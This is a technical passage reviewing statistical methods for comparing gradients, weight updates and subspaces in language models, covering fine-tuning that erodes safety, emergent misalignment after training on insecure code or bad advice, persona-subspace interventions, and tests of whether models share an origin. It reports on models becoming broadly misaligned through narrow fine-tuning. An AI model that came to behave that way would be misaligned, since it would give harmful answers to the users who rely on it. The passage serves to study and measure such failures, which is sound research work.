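Fine-tuning can raise the safety loss even if its gradient starts out orthogonal to the direction that affects safety, as a model with two parameters shows. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is x + xy, the safety loss is 50y², and training starts at (0, 0). The fine-tuning gradient there is (1, 0), which is orthogonal to the y direction. As training lowers x, the gradient's y component, which equals x, becomes negative, so y increases. The safety loss is about 0.00125 at training time t = 0.1 and about 0.020, or 16 times as large, at t = 0.2.

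This is a good argument against treating a small cosine at the start of training as proof of safety, but a weaker one against applying a projection throughout training. In the example, removing the y component from every step would keep y at zero. Springer and colleagues reply that the sensitive subspace rotates as the weights change, so a fixed projection would gradually become outdated. How quickly this happens has to be measured.

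Their proof also assumes that H g has a substantial component in the sensitive subspace, which they did not measure because it required too much computation. Their experiments test a simpler score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where F is the Fisher matrix and ΔW is the finished update as a vector, both randomly projected to 4,096 dimensions. They computed this score for two models fine-tuned on seven datasets.

With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmless datasets from harmful ones. It failed for 100 instruction examples chosen with the gradient-matching method of He and colleagues, although fine-tuning on them raised one model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. It also failed to track harmfulness under LoRA. Because the score grows with the square of the update's length, a dataset that moves the weights farther scores higher even if its direction is no more dangerous. Dividing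 by the squared length, or computing F from ordinary text, would show whether the safety directions add any information.

Springer and colleagues describe safety loss as inevitable when their conditions hold, but not every run necessarily meets them. One of their models scored 1.11 for harmfulness before LoRA training and 1.10 after training on dialogue summaries or mathematics.

### The same directions in activations and gradients

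Nadaf took the candidate directions from a model's activations instead of its weights. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The average differences in activations gave a persona subspace of at most four dimensions, out of 5,120, at each of three layers. Nadaf fixed this subspace before any harmful fine-tuning.

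Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every forward pass, and stopped removing it before testing. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank instead gave 27.5%.

The random control removes as many dimensions as the intervention does, but the model uses those dimensions less. Four random directions would hold about 0.08% of the activations' squared length, while the persona directions hold considerably more. Removing other heavily used directions would be a stricter test. The intervention also eliminated the bad advice that the training data taught, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent a reckless character at all.

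In a separate experiment, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weight gradient, so that the trained matrices could not learn to write along them. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter. The two experiments aren't exactly matched, because the activation runs adapted seven types of weight matrix and the gradient runs only two. But each had its own control, and the difference between their results is far too large to be noise.

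The difference makes sense because projecting the activations removes persona activity however it arose, while projecting the gradient only stops fine-tuning from writing new activity directly along the persona directions. Suppose one layer passes its output to a second layer, whose existing weights turn a certain signal into persona activity. Fine-tuning can strengthen that signal in the first layer without writing along any persona direction, so projecting the gradient does not prevent the resulting persona activity.

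However, updates along the persona directions alone can produce a good deal of both the harmful generalization and the intended learning, much like updates along the leading alignment directions of Ponkshe and colleagues. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along the persona directions, at most 12 of the 5,120 output dimensions, misalignment still reached 11.5%, and the model learned the narrow task about 63% as well as with unfiltered gradients. Nadaf did not test 12 random directions, so it is unclear how much of this is specific to the persona.

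Nadaf also built an eight-dimensional subspace from the weight updates of models that were already misaligned, and prevented a new fine-tuning run from changing the weights within it. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The constraint also greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, while constraining a random subspace left that ability intact.

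## Matched controls and significance tests

Random directions are a weak baseline for single gradients, just as random subspaces were in the search for a safety subspace. A better control resembles the direction of interest in everything except the property being studied, and a better significance test calculates the chance level from the real vectors rather than from the number of dimensions.

### Thresholds based on dimension alone

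Tuddenham, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2022), in *Orthogonalising gradients to speedup neural network optimisation*, proposed calling a cosine between two vectors with N entries significant if its absolute value exceeds 4/√N, which is four standard deviations under the isotropic null. They pointed out that even a cosine of 0.1 easily passes in 10,000 dimensions, where the threshold is 0.04.

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Stochastic Optimization Behavior at the Layer Update Level*, used a similar threshold, √(ln N/N), to find which layers receive non-random updates. They trained image classifiers (ResNets of three sizes) on CIFAR-10 and computed the cosine between each layer's gradients at successive steps. Only layers close to the output or to skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, had clearly non-random updates by this rule. They concluded that meaningful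 updates happen mainly near the output.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an update may be meaningful even when its cosine is below the threshold. A cosine above the threshold also doesn't show that an update is meaningful. In Yeh and colleagues' text classifier, the layers with the largest cosines gave the worst attributions. If successive gradients shared a large component, their cosine would exceed the threshold whether or not that component helped the network learn.

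This problem grows with model size, because the threshold shrinks but the common component may not shrink with it. With a billion parameters, the threshold 4/√N is 0.00013, so a typical pair of gradients exceeds it if a common component, such as text format, accounts for more than 0.013% of their squared length. Almost any two gradients from one language model would therefore count as significantly aligned.

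Standardized effect sizes can be just as misleading. The most common one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. If two conditions differ by 0.001 in average cosine and the standard deviation in N dimensions is 1/√N, then d is 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions, 1 in a million and 100 in ten billion, although the difference in cosine is the same. Nadaf reports effect sizes but does not base any conclusion on whether they pass a threshold.

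### The first step of fine-tuning

Nadaf's study of emergent misalignment shows that a random baseline can mislead badly. It uses 195 probes, each a prompt with one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length. For each probe, the margin is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. Nadaf took both answers from the same pool, sampled from three misaligned models, so that the margin would not simply measure a difference in writing style.

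For each dataset, Nadaf took the direction of the first Adam step on 64 examples and computed its cosine with the gradient of each probe's margin, at the original weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A positive cosine means the step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one.

| Direction | Mean cosine | In standard deviations of the random direction's cosines |
|---|---|---|
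| Step on the probes' own misaligned answers | 0.0734 | 8,600 |
| Insecure code with shuffled answers | 0.0317 | 3,700 |
| Benign chat | 0.0235 | 2,700 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 | 2,300 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 | 2,100 |
| Insecure code framed as educational | 0.0179 | 2,100 |
| Complete updates of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 | 320 to 430 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 | 0.3 |

The step on the probes' own misaligned answers is a check on the method, since its cosine should be high by construction.

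The cosine for insecure code is about 6,800 times that of the random direction. Benign chat has a higher cosine than insecure code, and so does the scrambled version of the insecure code, in which the answers no longer match the prompts. The large ratio is therefore not strong evidence that insecure code pushes the model towards misalignment. Even the smallest cosine from real training is about 80 times the 4/√N threshold.

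The size of the cosine also doesn't track how misaligned a model becomes. The complete updates of the three misaligned models had cosines five to seven times smaller than that of a first step on insecure code, and smaller than that of a first step on benign chat. Those models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice rather than code, so the difference in training data confounds the comparison. A long training run can also end up far from the direction of its first step, as in the two-variable valley.

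Nadaf leaves open why every direction built from text raises the margin. One possibility is that training on surprising text makes the model less confident, which shifts probability towards answers it considered unlikely. The original model strongly prefers the aligned answers on average, so this shift would raise the margin, and it would be greatest for scrambled data. However, in another of Nadaf's experiments, fine-tuning made the aligned answers more likely rather than less.

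### The same code under two framings

The remedy is to compare two datasets that share as much as possible. In the original study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and on the same code presented as material for a security course. The educational framing largely removed the broad misalignment. If u₁ and u₂ are the first steps on the two datasets, then for each probe

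∇M · u₁ − ∇M · u₂ = ∇M · (u₁ − u₂)

Taking the difference between the two steps cancels anything they share, such as the general effect of training on code. Differences between probes in topic, difficulty or length also matter much less, because both steps are compared with the same margin gradient.

The cosine for insecure code was higher by 0.00142 on average, about 7% of the shared level. Pairing was essential for detecting such a small gap. Across prompts, the values for the two framings had a correlation of 0.988. If two measurements have equal spread and correlation r, the standard deviation of their difference is √(2(1 − r)) times that of either one. Here the factor is 0.16, so pairing should raise Cohen's d from 0.08 to about 0.5. Nadaf reports 0.080 without pairing and 0.502 with it. Because the gap is the same in both cases, neither value of d is very informative by itself.

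To test the gap, Nadaf used a sign-flip test, a kind of permutation test. If the framing made no difference, each paired difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test gives every difference a random sign, averages them, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random averages at least as large as the real one) / (10,000 + 1)

None of the random averages was as large as the observed one, so p is 0.0001, the lowest value the test can return. The difference was positive for 69% of prompts. A cruder test that only counts positive and negative differences would give a p-value of about 0.001.

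The 195 probes come from 75 distinct prompts and their paraphrases. Paraphrases of the same prompt share a topic and difficulty, so their results are not independent. Nadaf therefore averaged the results within each prompt cluster and treated the 75 clusters as the sample. Counting all 195 probes separately could make the standard error up to 1.6 times too small. In the tests of behaviour, Nadaf collected 5,200 answers to only eight questions, so treating the answers as independent could make the standard error up to 25 times too small.

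Averaging over prompts doesn't remove every chance effect. The 95% interval for the random direction's mean cosine ran from 0.0000016 to 0.0000041, which excludes zero, so by the usual standard a random vector significantly favours misaligned answers. This can happen because the probes' gradients have a component in common, and a random vector will lean slightly towards or away from it. If the gradients' average cosine with each other is about 0.1, a mean cosine of this size is typical for a single random vector.

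The sign-flip test has the same weakness, because it treats the two training steps as fixed. A low p-value suggests that these two steps would also differ on other prompts, but not that steps on other training examples would. The gap of 0.00142 is about 500 times the random vector's mean cosine, so chance alignment with an isotropic random direction can't explain it. But real batches share structure with the probes, so their cosines could vary much more than those of random vectors. Repeating the measurement on several batches of 64 examples would show how much they vary.

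In full fine-tuning runs with three seeds per dataset, the margin rose by an average of 39.5 units of log-probability after 375 steps on insecure code and by 35.0 on the educational version. The ordering is the same as at the first step, which is somewhat reassuring because it no longer depends on a single batch.

The effect is small, however. It was measured with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from the other, minus the reverse probability. Delta was 0.075, so the value for a random prompt under insecure code exceeds the value for another random prompt under the educational framing about 54% of the time.

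The models' behaviour did not show the expected difference either. Nadaf sampled 400 answers per model, and another language model judged them. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those fine-tuned on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of the expected order. This is weak evidence that the framing has no effect, because there were only eight questions and the judge used a coarse scale. But the gradient result has no support from the models' behaviour.

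A paired comparison measures only the total difference between the two datasets. The framings differ in both wording and implied intent, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Another of Nadaf's experiments addresses this more directly by adding a prompt that made bad behaviour unsurprising. This reduced the first step's effect on the margin, compared with a scrambled prompt of the same length. The scrambled prompt's own effect was only about a tenth as large, so the extra words alone can't explain most of the reduction.

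### Squared projections

Nadaf argues against replacing the cosine with the share of a step's squared length that lies in a subspace associated with misalignment. The most basic problem is that this share has no sign, so a step towards misalignment and the exact opposite step have the same share, although one raises the margin and the other lowers it. The cosine distinguishes them, and it was negative for 7 of the 75 prompts even with insecure code.

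The same limitation applies to subspace overlap. Two weight updates that are exact opposites have an overlap of 1.

Nadaf also objects that the share hardly moves from its chance level. In a space of P dimensions, a random step has an expected share of k/P in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 8 and the roughly 14 billion parameters in this model, that is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The standard deviation is √(2/k) times the expected share, so for k = 200 it is 10% of that share. A threshold of twice the chance level would then be ten standard deviations above chance and would miss a real excess of 50%.

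A common component in the gradients can narrow the spread further, which inflates standardized effect sizes. If the standard deviation is 0.5% of the average, two datasets that differ by 4% have a Cohen's d of 8. Nadaf overstates this objection for small subspaces, where a random step's share does vary. With k = 8, its standard deviation is half its average. The missing sign, however, is a problem for subspaces of any size.

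Nadaf recommends checking three things before running an experiment: that the statistic can take either sign, that it varies between the units of analysis, and that any threshold is within the range the statistic could plausibly reach. The last check needs only a simulation of the null, which takes much less work than running an experiment that could not have produced a positive result.

### 657 times chance

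One of Nadaf's main results also uses the random baseline. In addition to the persona subspaces used in the projection experiments, Nadaf built a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of medicine, finance, sports and code. These domain subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the domain subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as chance would predict.

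Nadaf applied the same procedure to two controls. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal or casual language, had an average overlap of 0.801, about 1,000 times chance. Subspaces for topic averaged 0.455, about 580 times chance. An overlap hundreds of times chance is therefore ordinary for subspaces built this way and is not evidence of anything special about personas.

Nadaf argues that the higher overlap for style is also uninformative, because formal language looks much the same in medicine as in code. This is reasonable, and it leads to the better question of whether the shared persona subspace lies inside the shared style subspace. For eight-dimensional versions of the two, the overlap was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. But 0.182 is also 116 times the chance level, so comparing it only with the random baseline would wrongly suggest that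 personas and style are closely related.

For this comparison, Nadaf also ran a permutation test that shuffled the labels "persona" and "style" among the eight domain subspaces. Eight subspaces can be divided into two labeled groups of four in only 70 ways, so p can't be much below 0.014, however clear the separation is. The reported value was 0.015. With so few arrangements, the size of the overlap is more informative than the p-value.

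A matched control can have a chance level well above the theoretical one. Nadaf measured how similar the activation shifts were in three misaligned models, after removing a component common to all three. The similarity was 0.90, far above both the theoretical chance level of 0.014 and the 0.11 reached by random LoRA adapters matched to the real ones. Adapters trained on harmless data with the same recipe would be an even stricter control.

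All these measurements come from one author, one model and one fine-tuning method. The model also became only weakly misaligned when Nadaf fine-tuned it on code. The experiments illustrate well how to choose a control, but they do not establish whether other models have the same persona structure.

### A test with an exact chance level

Chance levels are easier to establish for the question of whether two models share an origin. The basic version of the shuffling test of Zhu and colleagues works as follows:

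1. Measure the similarity between the weights of model A and model B.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units, along with their connections.
3. Measure the similarity between the shuffled A and B.
4. Repeat the shuffling T times.
5. Divide one plus the number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as the original by T + 1. This is the p-value, apart from a random rule for breaking ties.

If the models are independent, the original A is one of many equally likely orderings, so its similarity to B is equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 values, and the p-value is exact. The test does not assume the isotropic null. The weights can have any distribution, including one with a large common component or a few dominant directions, because every shuffled copy has the same distribution as the original.

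The test is exact if two assumptions about A hold. Its random starting weights must be equally likely in any order, as they are with standard initialization methods. Its training must also treat all units alike, so that shuffling the starting weights and then training gives the same network as training and then shuffling. Ordinary gradient descent and Adam meet this condition, but a learning rate that depended on a unit's position would not. The theorem holds however B's developer trained B, so A's developer can trust a low p-value without trusting B's developer.

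With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be below 0.01. This is too coarse for comparing many models, since one or two of the 141 unrelated pairs in the study would reach 0.01 by chance. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. For each layer, it matches A's units to B's by cosine similarity. The pairing is a random ordering if the models are independent, but in related models each unit tends to match the unit with the same index. A rank correlation converts the pairing into a p-value, and a standard formula combines the p-values from all layers.

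For the related pairs, the combined p-values were below 10^−307, about the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. One of the related models, Llemma, was initialized from Llama 2 and then trained on 750 billion more tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Two other models of the same size and architecture had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

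One control used two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, the weight-based p-values were between 0.64 and 0.82. As the theory predicts, training on the same data did not make the models look related. The test would also treat a model trained on another model's outputs as independent of it, so it detects shared weights but not every kind of copying.

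Comparing the models' behaviour would have been a poor way to tell whether they were related. CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from it in next-token probabilities than two independently trained models differed from each other. Earlier work had also found the raw distance between weights unreliable, because some related pairs were farther apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues separated the pairs reliably by comparing the same distance with its value for shuffled copies. Shuffling gives each pair its own baseline instead of applying a single cutoff to all models.

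Someone who copies a model can easily evade the exact test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which leaves the outputs unchanged but destroys the match. Many language models have two weight matrices feeding the same hidden units, so a more robust version matches the two models' units separately on each matrix and checks whether the pairings agree. This version can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably reused in a smaller model. It has no exact guarantee, but its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. Neither version can determine which of two related models came first.

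Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, took a different approach based on rotations. They find the rotation that best aligns the word embeddings of two models, then the reordering of coordinates that is closest to this rotation. If the models are unrelated, they assume that every rotation is equally likely. For embeddings with n dimensions, they then estimate the p-value as

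p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

Here c measures how well the rotation matches the reordering, and its maximum is n. The factor n! corrects for choosing the best of n! possible reorderings. In one test, the 896-dimensional embeddings of a small Qwen model were replaced with new ones trained from zero. Early in training, c was 94.5, which would be overwhelming evidence for a reordering fixed in advance but was not significant after the correction. By the end, c was 325.9 and p was about 10^−20,806.

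Zhang and Goldstein call such p-values an accurate assessment of the probability that unrelated models would match this well. That is true only if their assumption of random rotations holds exactly. This assumption is less secure than one of random orderings, because reordering the coordinates doesn't change how Adam treats them, but rotating them does. The probability that the assumption is wrong is realistically far larger than 10^−20,806. The method's results in practice are better evidence. It classified every pair in a benchmark correctly, and it found no significant match between models with different starting weights, even after they were trained on the same data.

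### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

Based on weight similarity, Yoon, Chun and colleagues publicly claimed in July 2025 that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch (*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, 2025). Huawei's research lab said that it had developed and trained the model independently (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025) and that the model referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The Decoder reported that someone had since deleted the analysis from GitHub.

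Yoon and colleagues based their accusation on the standard deviation of the entries in each of four attention matrices, computed for every layer. This gives four profiles per model, which show how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer. The profiles of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927. Most other pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

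Two findings give the result some support. This fingerprint classified 99.6% of pairs correctly in the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used. Yoon and colleagues, who accuse Huawei of building a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parts for each token) from a smaller ordinary model, also found strongly similar profiles in a documented case where developers had done this.

However, the correlation does not have an exact chance level. Qwen2.5-14B has only 48 layers, and if neighbouring layers have similar values, they provide far fewer than 48 independent observations. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between other models suggest that many profiles have a common shape, so zero is the wrong baseline. Shuffling a matrix's entries can't provide a better baseline, because it doesn't change their standard deviation. The most useful control would be two models with similar architectures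 and training recipes but independent starting weights. If their correlations also reached 0.9, the accusation would lose most of its support.

Testing whether individual units or embedding coordinates match would be more decisive than comparing profiles. Zhang and Goldstein include Pangu Pro MoE in their comparison of 25 models, but list it among models of unclear origin.

### Choosing a baseline

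The right baseline depends on the question. This table lists the main baselines from least to most specific, except for repeated measurement, which comes last because it is useful alongside any of the others.

| Baseline | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Do the two directions have anything in common? | Whether the common part is only format, architecture or training method |
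| Shuffled data | Does the result depend on how prompts and answers fit together? | Whether shuffling changed something else, such as how surprising the data is |
| Unrelated task | Would any training of this kind give a similar value? | Which of the many differences between the tasks matters |
| Matched twin | Does the one property that differs between the datasets matter? | Whether the difference is large enough to affect behaviour |
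| Second seed or batch | How much does the value change when nothing of interest changes? | What causes the similarity |

A shuffling test is exact only when the null hypothesis makes the shuffled and original versions equally likely. Shuffling hidden units meets this condition for independently trained models, but shuffling the answers in a dataset does not, because it produces text that no one would write. In Nadaf's measurement, the shuffled data had a higher cosine than the original, so using it as a baseline would have suggested that insecure code pushes the model away from misalignment.

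Repeating a run with a second seed, from the same base model and on the same data, provides a ceiling for the similarity between task vectors. For tests of shared origin, two models trained from different starting weights provide a floor, because they differ only in their weights.

A researcher who can do only one extra training run should choose it according to the claim. If the claim is that two tasks are nearly unrelated because their updates have a small cosine, the extra run should repeat one of the tasks with a different seed, so that the cosine between the two same-task updates can serve as a ceiling. Claiming that two updates are similar because both affect safety instead requires a run on matched data that lacks the safety-relevant content.
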